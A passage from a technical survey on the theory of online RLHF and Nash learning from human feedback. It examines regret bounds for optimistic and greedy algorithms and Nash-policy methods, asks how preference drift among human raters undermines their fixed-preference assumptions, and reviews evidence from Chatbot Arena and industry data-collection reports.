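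The proof also relies on the bonus, which makes the learner's estimate at least as high as the true reward for every response. Zhao and colleagues use this to show that the squared error can be averaged over responses from the current policy. The learner is about to test those responses, so a round with a large loss also gives it a lot of information. The error is at most twice the bonus, and the squared bonuses add up to a multiple of D.

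Earlier proofs also bounded each round's loss by a bonus, but they dropped the KL terms and summed the bonuses without squaring them, so their regret bounds grow as √T.

Zhao and colleagues say that standard techniques extend their result to comparisons, but they do not give the proof. Wang and colleagues have since proved a bound of the same form for an optimistic algorithm that learns from Bradley-Terry comparisons.

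Dividing the regret by T shows that the number of comparisons needed to reach a target error ε grows like 1/(βε) instead of 1/ε². With other factors equal, this reduces the number of comparisons by a factor of β/ε. For β = 0.1, the learner needs a tenth as many comparisons at a target error of 0.01, but no fewer at a target error of 0.1 or more.

Ji and colleagues show that this limit is a property of the problem for K options with no prompts. A version of the same algorithm has regret of about (K/β)·log² T when β is at least √(K/T), and about √(KT) when β is smaller. They prove that no algorithm can improve on either rate by more than logarithmic factors. With 1,000 options, the logarithmic rate applies after about 100,000 rounds at β = 0.1, and after about 2.5 million at β = 0.02.

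### Greedy sampling

Bonuses are hard to compute for a large language model, but Wu and colleagues show that logarithmic regret is possible without them. Their algorithm fits a reward to all past comparisons by maximum likelihood and adopts the best regularised policy for that reward. It then samples one response from this policy and another from π₀, asks which is preferred, and refits the reward. The algorithm is "greedy" because it relies on its current estimate, though its policy remains random because of the KL penalty.

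That randomness replaces the bonus. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, every policy the learner can adopt gives each response at least e^(−1/β) times its probability under π₀, and at most e^(1/β) times. Every response that π₀ can produce therefore keeps a positive probability of being sampled, so the learner continues to collect evidence about it.

Wang and colleagues turn this into a short proof, which is easiest to follow with direct rewards:

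- **The fit is accurate on past data.** Take the expected squared error of the current fit under each of the t − 1 past policies. These errors add up to at most a constant times log(NT), so their average is about log(NT)/(t − 1).
- **Past data resemble present data.** Any two of the learner's possible policies give a response probabilities that differ by a factor of at most e^(2/β). The squared error that determines the current loss is therefore at most e^(2/β) times the error under any past policy.
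- **The errors shrink like 1/t.** Averaging over the past rounds bounds the current squared error by about e^(2/β)·log(NT)/(t − 1). Summing over rounds adds a factor of log T.

For Bradley-Terry comparisons they obtain, up to constants,

Regret(T) ≤ (1/β) · e^(2/β) · log T · log(NT).

Since comparisons reveal only reward differences, this proof tracks errors in those differences, measured against a response from π₀. Wu and colleagues' original bound depends on β in the same way, but has D in place of log T. Both papers also cover general preference functions, with larger exponents.

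These formulas assume rewards between 0 and 1. If rewards can reach R, the exponent becomes 2R/β. A wider range also lowers κ, which adds a factor of about 1/κ².

The amount of randomness falls quickly as the penalty weakens, and the bound grows accordingly.

| β | Lowest probability of a response, relative to π₀ | Greedy factor, (1/β)·e^(2/β) | Optimistic factor, 1/β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 61% | 1.4 | 0.5 |
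| 1 | 37% | 7.4 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 14% | 109 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 0.7% | 110,000 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 0.005% | 4.9 billion | 10 |

The theorem holds for any positive β as long as π₀ gives every response some probability, but at β = 0.1 the bound is too loose to be useful for a realistic run. Even with the factor log(NT) set to 1, the bound on average error stays above 1 until about 120 billion comparisons.

The last two columns multiply different quantities, log T for greedy sampling and D for optimism. Greedy sampling has the better bound when e^(2/β)·log T is smaller than D. For a million rounds and D = 1,000, β must be above about 0.47. At β = 0.1, D would have to exceed 6.7 billion. Wu and colleagues leave open whether the exponential factor is necessary for greedy sampling.

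Small simulations fit this pattern. Wang and colleagues ran both kinds of algorithm for 5,000 rounds on a problem with three prompts and three responses, varying β from 2 down to 0.0005. Greedy sampling had much lower regret under strong and moderate penalties, but optimism did better once the penalty became weak. Wu and colleagues compared the two approaches at β = 1 with six responses. Regret grew at a similar rate for both and was slightly higher for greedy sampling. Neither experiment changed the reward during a run.

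### Regret for the top-ranked response

The usual regret depends both on whether a learner can identify the best response and on whether its policy gives every response the right probability. A learner may achieve the first long before the second, so *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* measures the first separately. It defines temperature-zero regret as the true reward of the best response minus the true reward of the response that the fitted reward ranks highest.

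This measure suits developers who will use the reward model to pick one response from many. It excludes the random responses that raters see during training, so it doesn't measure the quality of the policy that collects the data.

For greedy online RLHF, the expected total of this regret stays below a fixed number however long the run lasts. The main condition is that, in every candidate reward function and for every prompt, the best response leads all others by at least some fixed margin. A fitted reward with the wrong top response then differs enough from the true reward for comparisons to reveal the error. The probability that the fit still has the wrong top response after t comparisons falls like e^(−ct) for some constant c. With c = 0.01, these probabilities add up to about 100, whether the run has a thousand rounds or a billion.

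The constant c can be extremely small. For pairwise comparisons it includes a factor e^(−8B/β), where B bounds the rewards after centring them on their average under π₀. With B = 1, this factor makes the bound about 3,000 times larger at β = 1, and more than 10³⁴ times larger at β = 0.1.

The margin is also a strong condition for language, where two responses may differ only by a comma and be equally good. The paper interprets it as a separation between candidate responses that users can tell apart. Its simulation used only six responses, but it still took 47 random problems to find one with a margin of at least 0.2 on all 20,000 prompts. On that problem, the fitted reward picked the best response for almost every prompt well before round 100, averaged over 50 runs at each of three penalty strengths.

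The result helps explain why online training can find good responses faster than a log T bound suggests. But total regret stays finite only if the learner eventually stops making mistakes, which requires the best response to each prompt to stay the same.

### What the proofs hold fixed

All of these proofs fix the reward or preference function, the reference model π₀, the prompt distribution and β before the first comparison.

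The analysis of greedy sampling relies on a fixed reward most in the averaging step, where the squared error falls as 1/(t − 1) because all t − 1 past rounds provide evidence about the same function. If only the latest n rounds described present preferences, the error would level off at around 1/n and regret would grow in proportion to T. The policy's randomness would not solve this. At β = 1, a response that raters have come to like still appears at least 37% as often as under π₀, so new evidence about it keeps arriving, but the fit weights old and new verdicts equally.

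The limits on probability ratios are relative to a single reference model, π₀. If developers replace π₀ each round with the latest policy, these limits compound, and after n updates a response's probability can fall to e^(−n/β) times its original value. At β = 1, ten updates can reduce it to about 0.005% of its original value, the same floor that a fixed π₀ guarantees at β = 0.1.

The assumption of a fixed prompt distribution connects accuracy on past prompts to accuracy on present ones. If users start to ask mostly medical questions, a small average error on earlier prompts may be a poor guide to the error on the new ones. The KL penalty limits changes in the responses but does not affect the prompts. The optimistic proof relies less on this assumption because the eluder dimension allows for the worst possible sequence of prompts.

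The true reward must also be one of the candidate functions. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies the case where it is not, for example because the candidates are too simple. Some error then remains even with unlimited data. The paper's regret bounds include explicit terms for this error, and its algorithms take the size of the mismatch as an input.

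Preference drift creates a similar mismatch, even if the true reward is on the list at every moment. If one response's reward is 0.2 higher than another's in half the comparisons and 0.2 lower in the rest, a model fit to the pooled data is always off by about 0.2. At β = 1, this adds about 0.005 to the regret per round, or 5,000 over a million rounds. Hong and colleagues do not cover this case because they assume the true reward is fixed.

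A logarithmic bound leaves much less room for such losses than a √T bound. With d = 10 and constants set to 1, the squared errors from round 1,001 to round 1,000,000 add up to about 69, and the unsquared errors to about 6,100. If preferences change during that period and the outdated policy loses 0.1 per round, the extra loss exceeds the logarithmic total after about 700 comparisons, which take less than five hours at 26,000 comparisons a week. It exceeds the √T total after about 61,000 comparisons, which take more than two weeks.

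However, a faster rate can shorten the run, which gives preferences less time to change. For d = 10, κ = 0.197 and a target error of 0.01, the formula d²/(κ²ε²) gives about 26 million comparisons, or almost 1,000 weeks at the same pace. The tenfold reduction at β = 0.1 brings this down to about 100 weeks, so the reward would still have to stay fixed for almost two years.

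## Where does Nash learning from human feedback need a fixed preference function?

Nash learning from human feedback replaces the reward score with a general preference function P and looks for a Nash policy, which no other policy beats more than half the time. P still has no time index, so drift breaks these proofs as well. The effects of drift are also harder to predict, because a Nash policy depends on the whole table of win probabilities. A change in one entry can alter how often the policy produces every response, including responses on which raters haven't changed their minds.

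### Reasons to drop the reward score

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) gave the approach its name. Two of the paper's reasons for the approach are that group preferences can be circular and that members of a group can want different things. Its example of the second has three responses and three types of rater. Type 1 always prefers y₂ to y₁, type 2 always prefers y₁ to y₃, and type 3 always prefers y₃ to y₂. Each type has no opinion on the other two pairs, and types 2 and 3 are equally common.

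Without a KL penalty, the policy that maximises a fitted Bradley-Terry reward always outputs y₁ if type 1 makes up less than a third of raters, and always outputs y₂ if it makes up more. The Nash policy outputs y₃ with probability equal to type 1's share of raters and splits the remaining probability evenly between y₁ and y₂. If that share rises from 32% to 35%, the reward-maximising policy switches from y₁ to y₂, while the Nash policy's probability for y₃ rises only from 32% to 35%, so the Nash policy is the steadier target under this kind of drift.

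Munos and colleagues also point out that fitted reward scores depend on which responses raters compared. A preference model takes both responses as input, so ideally it does not depend on which pairs were compared. They argue that developers can therefore keep the preference model from one round to the next and add new data. This holds when only the responses change, but if the population of raters changes, the old data describe a different preference function.

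Preference models can also be more accurate than reward models. Ye and colleagues trained one of each from the same 8-billion-parameter language model and the same comparisons. On reasoning tasks, the preference model picked the better response 94.8% of the time and the reward model 87.8%. In the other three categories, they differed by less than two percentage points. Seeing two responses side by side may make a model better at comparing them, so the preference model's higher accuracy isn't evidence of cyclic preferences.

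### The Nash policy of a three-response cycle

Suppose that a beats b with probability 1/2 + u, b beats c with probability 1/2 + v, and c beats a with probability 1/2 + w, where u, v and w are all positive. Without a KL penalty, a policy with probabilities p(a), p(b) and p(c) is a Nash policy if no single response beats it more than half the time. The chance of beating it exceeds one half by

- u·p(b) − w·p(c) for response a,
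- v·p(c) − u·p(a) for response b,
- w·p(a) − v·p(b) for response c.

All three are zero when p(a) : p(b) : p(c) = v : w : u, so each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. When every margin is 1/6, as in the earlier example with three groups of raters, the policy writes each response a third of the time. If a's chance of beating b rises to 5/6, the margin between them becomes 1/3 and the other two stay at 1/6. The policy then writes c half the time and a and b a quarter of the time each, even though no rater has changed their mind about c.

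### Computing a Nash policy from a known preference function

Some papers on Nash learning bound the number of updates an algorithm needs to compute a Nash policy when it can already evaluate P. Others bound the number of human comparisons it needs to learn P. Ye and colleagues make this distinction, describing the work of Munos and colleagues as a study of optimisation and their own as a study of statistics. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) likewise notes that Munos and colleagues assume a known preference model.

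Their algorithm, Nash-MD, starts from π₀ and repeats two steps with a step size η:

1. Mix the current policy with the initial one, giving each response a probability proportional to πₙ(y)^(1−ηβ) · π₀(y)^(ηβ).
2. Multiply the probability of each response by exp(η · P(y beats the mixture)) and rescale.

The theorem covers policies that store a separate probability for every response, and it requires exact win probabilities. If π* is the Nash policy of the game with a KL penalty, each update satisfies

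KL(π*, πₙ₊₁) ≤ (1 − ηβ) · KL(π*, πₙ) + 2η².

With a step size of 2/(β(n + 2)), the divergence after n updates is at most 8/(β²(n + 1)). At β = 0.1, this bound reaches 0.01 after about 80,000 updates. These updates require no new human comparisons because the preference model supplies all the win probabilities.

This is last-iterate convergence: the final policy itself approaches the Nash policy. Many older methods guarantee this only for the average of all the policies in a run, which for language models would mean storing every version. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025) compare the known rates in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*. The table shows four of them, without constants and logarithmic factors. SPO and INPO are self-play methods, in which a policy improves by competing against itself.

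| Method | Error after n updates | Policy that converges |
|---|---|---|
| SPO | 1/√n, without a KL penalty | Average of all policies |
| INPO | 1/n, if policies stay near π₀ | Last policy |
| Nash-MD | 1/n | Last policy |
| EGPO | (1 − ηβ)ⁿ, plus an error from noise | Last policy |

When preferences form a cycle, self-play tends to cycle too. A policy that mostly writes a moves towards c, which beats a, then towards b, and then back to a. To counter this, EGPO first makes a trial update against the current policy, then returns to the starting point and makes the real update against the trial policy. If ηβ = 0.01, about 460 updates reduce the error by a factor of 100.

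Such a count is a poor measure of human labor. According to Zhou and colleagues, noise with variance σ² in the estimated win probabilities leaves a permanent error of about σ²/(ηβ²). With η = β = 0.1 and constants set to 1, keeping that error below 0.01 requires a variance of at most 0.00001. If the estimates came from new human judgments, the algorithm would need about 25,000 judgments per response each time it evaluated win probabilities, which it does twice per update.

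In *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) count both updates and comparisons. They prove that plain self-play with gradient steps converges if the KL penalty is strong enough. To remove that condition, they add a second penalty for moving away from a recent version of the policy, approximately solve the resulting easier game, and repeat. They relate this to the older Mirror-Prox method, which approximates such a step with two best responses.

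The number of comparisons in their theorem grows as 1/ε² for a list of responses without prompts, and as 1/ε⁴ in their more general setting with prompts. With ε = 0.01 and constants set to 1, that is 10,000 and 100 million comparisons. Their algorithm uses each comparison for one gradient step and then discards it, so outdated comparisons don't accumulate. But the self-play steps within each game shrink as 1/n, so the policy responds more and more slowly to new comparisons.

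### How drift affects these algorithms

If developers train against a frozen preference model, preference drift doesn't invalidate the Nash-MD theorem. The algorithm converges at the guaranteed rate to the Nash policy for the preferences the model learned, even if raters no longer hold them.

The theorem fails if developers replace the preference model during the run. The inequality above has the same π* on both sides, so it has no term for the jump in divergence that can occur when the target moves between two updates. Progress afterwards is slow because the steps shrink. By update 10,000, each step removes only 0.02% of the remaining divergence. If P changes at that point and then stays fixed, reducing the new divergence by a factor of 100 takes until about update 100,000, even without the noise term 2η². Methods that return the average of all policies also keep policies trained for the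 old preferences in that average.

### Learning the preference function from comparisons

Ye and colleagues assume only that the unknown P belongs to a known list of N candidate functions, and that the learner has a solver that computes the exact Nash policy of any candidate. Their online algorithm uses the same loop as Xiong and colleagues' algorithm, with a preference function in place of the reward. The main policy is the Nash policy of the function that best fits all past comparisons, and the second policy is the one whose outcome against the main policy is most uncertain.

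For each candidate function, the uncertainty calculation divides how far it disagrees with the fitted function about a contest's outcome by how far the two disagree on the comparisons already made, plus a small constant. The contest's uncertainty is the largest such ratio over all candidates, so it is high when some candidate nearly agrees with the fitted function on past comparisons but predicts a different result.

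The theorem sets the number of rounds n to the smallest number that is at least twice the eluder coefficient D, a cap on the sum of the squared uncertainties. The batch size is

m = 18n · log(2nN/δ) / ε².

With probability at least 1 − δ, the main policy in at least one round is then within ε of the Nash policy, and developers use a validation set to find it. For D = 18, a million candidates, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, the run needs 36 rounds of about 1.4 million comparisons each, or 49 million in total. Collecting 26,000 comparisons a week, it would take about 36 years.

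The proof has the same structure as Xiong and colleagues' proof for rewards, and drift breaks it at the same steps. A good round here is one whose squared uncertainty is at most 1/2. Such a round must exist because the squared uncertainties sum to at most n/2. In that round, a small error on past comparisons implies a small error on the contest that matters.

In each of the three rounds of their experiment, Ye and colleagues refitted the preference model to all earlier data. The final model won 17.7% of comparisons with a GPT-4 reference model on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, compared with 9.4% for the best model trained on a fixed dataset. As in the experiment by Xiong and colleagues, one frozen model provided all the training labels.

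### A bilinear model of preferences

A finite list of candidates is hard to relate to language models. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, instead describe each response by d known features φ(x, a) and set

P(x, a, b) = σ(φ(x, a)ᵀ Θ* φ(x, b)).

The unknown d × d matrix Θ* is skew-symmetric, meaning that transposing it flips its sign. Swapping the two responses therefore flips the sign of the number inside σ, so the two win probabilities add up to 1. The rank of Θ* is at most 2r, so when r is small, a few patterns account for all preferences.

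Two features are enough for preferences to form a cycle. For example, suppose a, b and c are equally spaced around a circle of radius 1, and the input to σ is 0.8 times the sine of the angle from the first response to the second. The sine of 120° is 0.87, so a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each with probability 2/3.

Lee and colleagues show that the shortfall of a Nash policy computed from an estimate of Θ* is at most proportional to the squared estimation error. Any policy ties with itself, whatever the matrix, so an estimation error can increase the shortfall only to the extent that the strongest opponent differs from the policy. The penalty keeps that opponent close to the policy when the shortfall is small. If g is the shortfall and e the estimation error, then up to constants g ≤ e·√(g/β) + e², so g is at most of order e²/β when β is small. The argument works for any strongly convex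 penalty, meaning one that curves upwards at least as fast as some parabola. Earlier proofs of fast rates relied on the exact formula for the best policy under a KL penalty.

The two algorithms analysed both need an exploration policy whose responses cover every direction in feature space. A number C measures coverage in the least-covered direction and is at most 1/d.

- **Greedy sampling** computes the Nash policy of the current estimate each round and compares its responses with those of the exploration policy. Up to constants, its regret is at most d⁴(log T)²/(βκC), and also at most d²·√T·log T/√(κC).
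- **Explore-then-commit** uses only the exploration policy at first, then estimates Θ* once with a method that favours low rank, and keeps the resulting Nash policy for the rest of the run. Its regret is about √(rT/β)/(κC²), or (rT²/(κ²C⁴))^(1/3) with a different exploration period, in both cases up to logarithmic factors.

The greedy-sampling theorem of Wu and colleagues does not need such coverage. However, Lee and colleagues give its bound for general preferences as e^(9/β) times (log T)², and e^(9/β) is about 10³⁹ when β = 0.1.

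The new bounds are still large. For d = 10, r = 1, κ = 0.2, β = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and the best possible coverage, the first bound for explore-then-commit guarantees an average error below 1 only after about 13 million comparisons. The better of the two greedy bounds requires about 135 million. All of these bounds assume that Θ* stays fixed. Explore-then-commit is especially vulnerable to changes in preferences, because once it commits, it stops learning and keeps the same policy until the end of the run.

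### One changed entry

In the three-group example, one third of raters rank the responses a, b, c. If some of them come to prefer b to a, their ranking becomes b, a, c, and only the a–b entry of the table changes. If slightly more than half of this group switches, a's chance of beating b falls from 2/3 to 0.49. The table shows the Nash policy as raters switch, both without a penalty and with β = 0.1 and an initial policy that writes each response equally often.

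| Chance that a beats b | Nash policy without penalty (a, b, c) | Nash policy at β = 0.1 (a, b, c) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.667 | 33.3%, 33.3%, 33.3% | 33.3%, 33.3%, 33.3% |
| 0.60 | 38.5%, 38.5%, 23.1% | 31.0%, 40.0%, 29.0% |
| 0.51 | 48.5%, 48.5%, 2.9% | 25.5%, 51.3%, 23.2% |
| 0.49 | 0%, 100%, 0% | 23.9%, 54.0%, 22.1% |

Without a penalty, the policy initially writes response a more often as a gets weaker. When a's chance of beating b then drops from 0.51 to 0.49, the cycle disappears because b now beats both other responses. The Nash policy jumps from writing b about half the time to always writing b. With the penalty, the same drop changes the probability of each response by at most three percentage points.

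The jump causes much less loss than its size suggests. If a learner kept the Nash policy for 0.51 after the change to 0.49, its strongest opponent would beat it only 51% of the time. In general, the chance of one policy beating another can't change by more than the largest change in any table entry. Suppose a learner were given the true table after each round and played that table's Nash policy in the next. Its total dynamic regret would be at most V plus the loss in the first round, however far the Nash policy moved. Real learners are never given the table, which is their main difficulty.

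A learner that pools old and new labels does worse. If half of its comparisons of a and b come from before the fall from 2/3 to 0.49 and half from after it, its fitted probability that a beats b is about 0.58. Without a penalty, the Nash policy for the fitted preferences outputs a and b about 40% of the time each and c about 19%. Under current preferences, b beats this policy 53.6% of the time.

Confidence sets also fail when preferences change. To learn from an existing dataset, Ye and colleagues use a set containing every candidate preference function whose squared differences from the fit, summed over all past comparisons, stay below log(N/δ), where N is the number of candidates. With a million candidates and δ = 0.05, this limit is about 17. The old and new probabilities each differ from the pooled estimate by 0.088, so after about 2,150 comparisons of a and b the set contains neither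 the old preference function nor the new one, and an algorithm that guards against every function in the set is guarding against the wrong ones.

### Following a moving equilibrium

Game theorists have studied a related problem in which two players repeatedly play a zero-sum game whose payoffs change. *Forgetting-Factor Regret for Online Zero-Sum Games* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one player's equilibrium strategy is 1 in the first half of the run and −1 in the second. A standard algorithm chooses the strategy that would have been best over all past rounds. It plays 1 until the change and then drifts down, reaching 1/3 three quarters of the way through the run and 0 at the end, only halfway to the new equilibrium. Its static regret nevertheless grows only like log T.

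*No-Regret Learning in Time-Varying Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) proves guarantees against the current equilibrium. One of its measures compares the players' payoff with the value of the current game. This measure would be useless for Nash learning by self-play, because even a bad policy wins half its contests against itself, and one half is the value of the game.

Their other measure, the duality gap, does carry over. It is the sum of what each player could gain by switching to the best reply, and in self-play it is twice the policy's shortfall. The total gap in their theorem grows more slowly than T as long as the payoffs change slowly enough overall. After a single change like the one from 2/3 to 0.49, it is still of order √T, as in a fixed game. The algorithm doesn't need to know in advance how much the game will change.

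Equilibria can jump when payoffs barely change, so their total movement can overstate the difficulty of learning in a changing game. *On the Convergence of No-Regret Learning Dynamics in Time-Varying Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by measuring the movement of approximate equilibria. In one of its constructions, the exact equilibria move by at least T/2 in total over T rounds, while a sequence of approximate equilibria has total variation arbitrarily close to zero, even when the approximation error is counted. The paper's algorithm, optimistic gradient descent, uses the last round's payoffs to predict the next. The sum of its squared equilibrium gaps is at most a constant times the sum of three terms: 1, the variation of the approximate equilibria, and the sum of the squared payoff changes. If both kinds of variation grow more slowly than T, play is close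 to equilibrium in almost every round.

Liu and colleagues set a stricter goal, that the latest strategy be good. They weight a gap from k rounds ago by ρᵏ, with ρ below 1. At ρ = 0.99, a gap from 100 rounds ago counts 37% as much as the current one, and a gap from 500 rounds ago less than 1%. For games with enough curvature, they prove that the weighted total tends to zero under simple gradient steps if the equilibrium's movement per round tends to zero. If the equilibrium keeps moving at a constant speed, the bound levels off above zero.

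A KL penalty provides curvature, but the theorem also requires a bound on how fast gradients change, and the KL penalty's gradient changes arbitrarily fast as a response's probability approaches zero. Applying the result to language models would require a lower bound on those probabilities.

None of these theorems covers one-bit comparisons. Zhang and colleagues assume that each player learns after every round how all of its options would have done against the opponent's strategy. For a language model, that would mean knowing the current win probability of every possible response. Anagnostides and colleagues assume the same kind of feedback, and Liu and colleagues need gradients or exact payoff values. A human verdict provides one noisy bit about one pair of responses. Estimating one win probability to within about 0.01 takes some 2,500 verdicts, and 1,000 responses form 499,500 pairs, so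 without further structure a learner would need more than a billion verdicts to learn what these players learn after one round.

Zhang and colleagues mention earlier work by Cardoso and colleagues in which the players may see only one entry of the payoff table per round. This feedback is closer to a comparison, although it reveals the payoff itself rather than a random verdict. But the benchmark in that earlier work is the equilibrium of the payoffs summed over the whole run, so the guarantee doesn't require the players to follow a moving equilibrium.

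## Do raters' preferences move while data is being collected?

People's standards for chatbot responses can rise a good deal within a few months, but their choice between two given responses can stay the same, and the theory of online RLHF uses only that choice. The best long-run data come from a public website where volunteers compare chatbots. The volunteers' standards became steadily harsher, but there is little sign that their choices changed on average after 2023. No published study appears to have asked the paid raters who label RLHF data to rejudge pairs they had already judged during a collection run.

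### How long collection lasts

The data collection runs that developers have described lasted weeks or months. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes a project at Anthropic that began with about 140,000 comparisons of responses from models without RLHF training. The researchers then gathered 22,000 more over about five weeks, using RLHF models that they updated roughly every week. For each update, they pooled new comparisons with old ones.

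Meta collected the 1.4 million comparisons described in *Llama 2* (2023) in 14 weekly batches, averaging about 100,000 a week. At that pace, the 930,000 comparisons in the 36-batch example would take about nine weeks instead of eight months. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta collected new preference labels in each of six rounds for the next generation. It trained the reward model on every label available at the time but ran DPO only on the latest batches, so the DPO step depended less on older labels. These accounts date from 2022 to 2024, and the leading developers may organise collection differently now.

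The raw labels from such runs can change even if raters' preferences stay fixed. Near-ties became more common over the Llama 2 batches because the models improved and their responses became harder to tell apart. Anthropic's final preference model likewise agreed with raters on 74% of comparisons from the earliest models and 67% of those from the online phase. To detect drift in preferences, researchers need judgments on the same question at different times.

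Public datasets rarely let researchers check whether raters' preferences moved during collection. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) note in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that these datasets usually contain the prompt, the two responses and the verdict, often with a timestamp. Rater identities are unreliable or missing, and there is usually no record of what a rater had seen before, how long they had been working or how heavy their workload was. An outside researcher therefore can't tell whether a shift in verdicts came from raters changing their minds or from a change in who was rating.

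### New instructions and new raters

If a developer starts telling raters to put safety ahead of helpfulness, the oracle's win probabilities can change overnight on every pair where the two conflict. Bai and colleagues collected one set of comparisons by asking which response was more helpful and another by asking which was more harmful. Preference models trained on only one set did much worse than chance on the other. The two sets had different prompts, so this doesn't isolate the effect of the instruction, but it shows how strongly two reasonable criteria can conflict. Nobody appears to have published a measurement of what happens when guidelines change partway through a run.

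If raters who give a share s of the verdicts are replaced, the pool's probability of preferring a to b changes by at most s. The change is s·(q − p), where p is the probability that the departing raters preferred a to b and q is the same probability for their replacements.

Anthropic's pool of raters changed during the project, and Bai and colleagues think its quality probably improved. At one stage, about 20 people produced roughly 80% of the data. If each of them contributed 4%, replacing five could change a win probability by at most 0.2. The change would be that large only if the old five always chose one response and the new five always chose the other. If the old five chose a response 50% of the time and the new five chose it 70% of the time, the win probability would change by 0.04.

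Even so, the choice of raters can decide close cases. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi et al., 2026) examined two datasets of human feedback and found that removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Similarly, Meta found that different vendors and annotation platforms could lead to markedly different models, although this was in the earlier training stage, where annotators write example responses instead of comparing them. Meta also added annotators throughout the Llama 2 data collection.

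### Raters who revise their criteria

People may not know what they want from a response until they have seen several. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) calls the resulting changes "criteria drift." In its user study, nine practitioners each spent up to 40 minutes using a tool that built automatic tests from their criteria and their thumbs-up or thumbs-down grades. They graded outputs from a language model, whose task was usually to extract well-known entities from tweets.

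Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them at first rejected any output that listed something other than a proper noun, but later decided it was enough for most of the entries to be proper nouns. Raters can hide such changes by trying to stay consistent with their earlier grades. One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output they didn't think was bad for this reason.

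Paid raters with a written guideline may change their criteria less than these participants, who were setting standards for their own use and graded one output at a time. The study also did not measure how many grades would have changed. Its explanation, that people adapted their criteria to the outputs they saw, is still a problem for the theory. If that is typical, criteria may never settle while the model keeps changing.

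When raters are asked the same question again, inconsistent answers alone are not evidence of drift. Under a fixed oracle with P(x, a, b) = 0.7, two verdicts on the same pair agree only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). Drift would appear as a change in the probabilities themselves, for example as a growing share of verdicts for one response.

*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a rhetorical habit in research papers, gave each of two annotators 80 hidden repeats. They kept 61 and 67 of their labels, respectively. The first annotator changed three labels to "annoying" and four away from it, which looks like noise. The second annotator's labels suggest a shift, with 5.6% of the items from 2026 labelled "annoying" in one batch and 10.0% in another on a different day, and no trend within either batch. The researchers had analysed the first batch before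 the second was labelled, which may have affected the annotator's judgment.

Two annotators in *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) rescored 250 texts for subjectivity. The correlation between each annotator's first and second scores was only 0.58 for one and 0.42 for the other, yet the correlation between the two annotators' second scores was 0.68. Both may have moved towards a shared idea of subjectivity. But the sample included texts on which they had first disagreed widely, which would make the first scores look unreliable even if neither annotator's idea of subjectivity had changed.

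Both studies are small, and neither involved comparing two responses. Ghafouri and colleagues expect preferences to be stable when one response is clearly better, and less stable when raters judge political neutrality, emotional support or controversial advice. They cite classic survey work by the political scientist Philip Converse, who asked people the same political questions at different times and found little relation between their answers on several issues.

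### Changes in a rater's circumstances

A rater's verdicts could also depend on mood, tiredness or stress. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk write the reward as r(x, a | s), where s is the rater's state, so that the pooled data follow

P(x, a, b) = average over states s of σ(r(x, a | s) − r(x, b | s)).

This average can be a fixed oracle even if every rater's mood changes by the hour, as long as the mix of states stays the same. It drifts if the mix changes, for example because a deadline makes everyone more tired in the last weeks. Hiring more raters would not average the change away, since raters under the same conditions may shift together.

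Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer this as a hypothesis to test. They say that most public evidence of psychological strain comes from people who moderate harmful content, and much less comes from people who rank chatbot responses.

### Harsher standards on Chatbot Arena

The largest study of changing judgments, *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), analysed 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, all on pairs of models whose versions did not change. The votes date from May 2023 to August 2024. Visitors to the site write a prompt, see responses from two anonymous models, and vote for one response, for a tie or for "both are bad".

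| What the researchers followed | Change per month, percentage points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| "Both are bad" votes on the same pair of models | +1.71 | 0.18 |
| The same, within one voter over time | +1.90 | 0.13 |
| The same, within one voter on one pair | +2.30 | 0.68 |
| The same, first votes only, by month of arrival | +1.25 | 0.13 |
| Stronger model's share of votes that pick a winner | +0.13 | 0.13 |
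| The same, January to August 2024 | 0.00 | 0.13 |

On 14 pairs with many votes in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. The share rose because existing voters became harsher and newcomers arrived with higher standards. A "voter" here is an identifier based on a network address, so some may be several people.

Chen and colleagues tested several other explanations. Controlling for the language, content and difficulty of prompts hardly changed the trend. After the 11 largest changes to the voting page, the share of "both are bad" votes moved up or down by 1.6 points on average, about as much as it did at dates when nothing had changed. However, the data don't include the text of prompts or responses, so the controls may have missed some shift towards harder questions.

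Raters' standards can become harsher while the oracle stays fixed. If raters lower every response's reward by the same amount, the differences between rewards stay the same, and so do the Bradley-Terry probabilities. This fits the last row of the table, where the 95% interval for the total change in the stronger model's share over the 7.4 months of 2024 runs from −1.9 to +1.9 points.

The 2023 data are less reassuring. In the first months, the stronger model's share fell to 9.4 points below its May level. It then partly recovered, but was still 4 to 6 points below from December on. These early figures come from few votes and few models. If the fall was real, though, at least one pair must have changed by as much as the average.

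The average can also stay flat while preferences on individual pairs change in opposite directions, so the Arena data don't give an upper bound on the total variation V. The votes that pick a winner are also a changing subset of all votes, because voters increasingly chose "both are bad".

A similar selection happens in RLHF. Bai and colleagues kept only comparisons in which the rater expressed more than the weakest preference. If raters become more reluctant to call a difference clear, the set of comparisons in the training data changes even though raters still choose the same responses. Such a shift directly affects judgments of whether a single response is acceptable, and Chen and colleagues warn against pooling these labels across periods.

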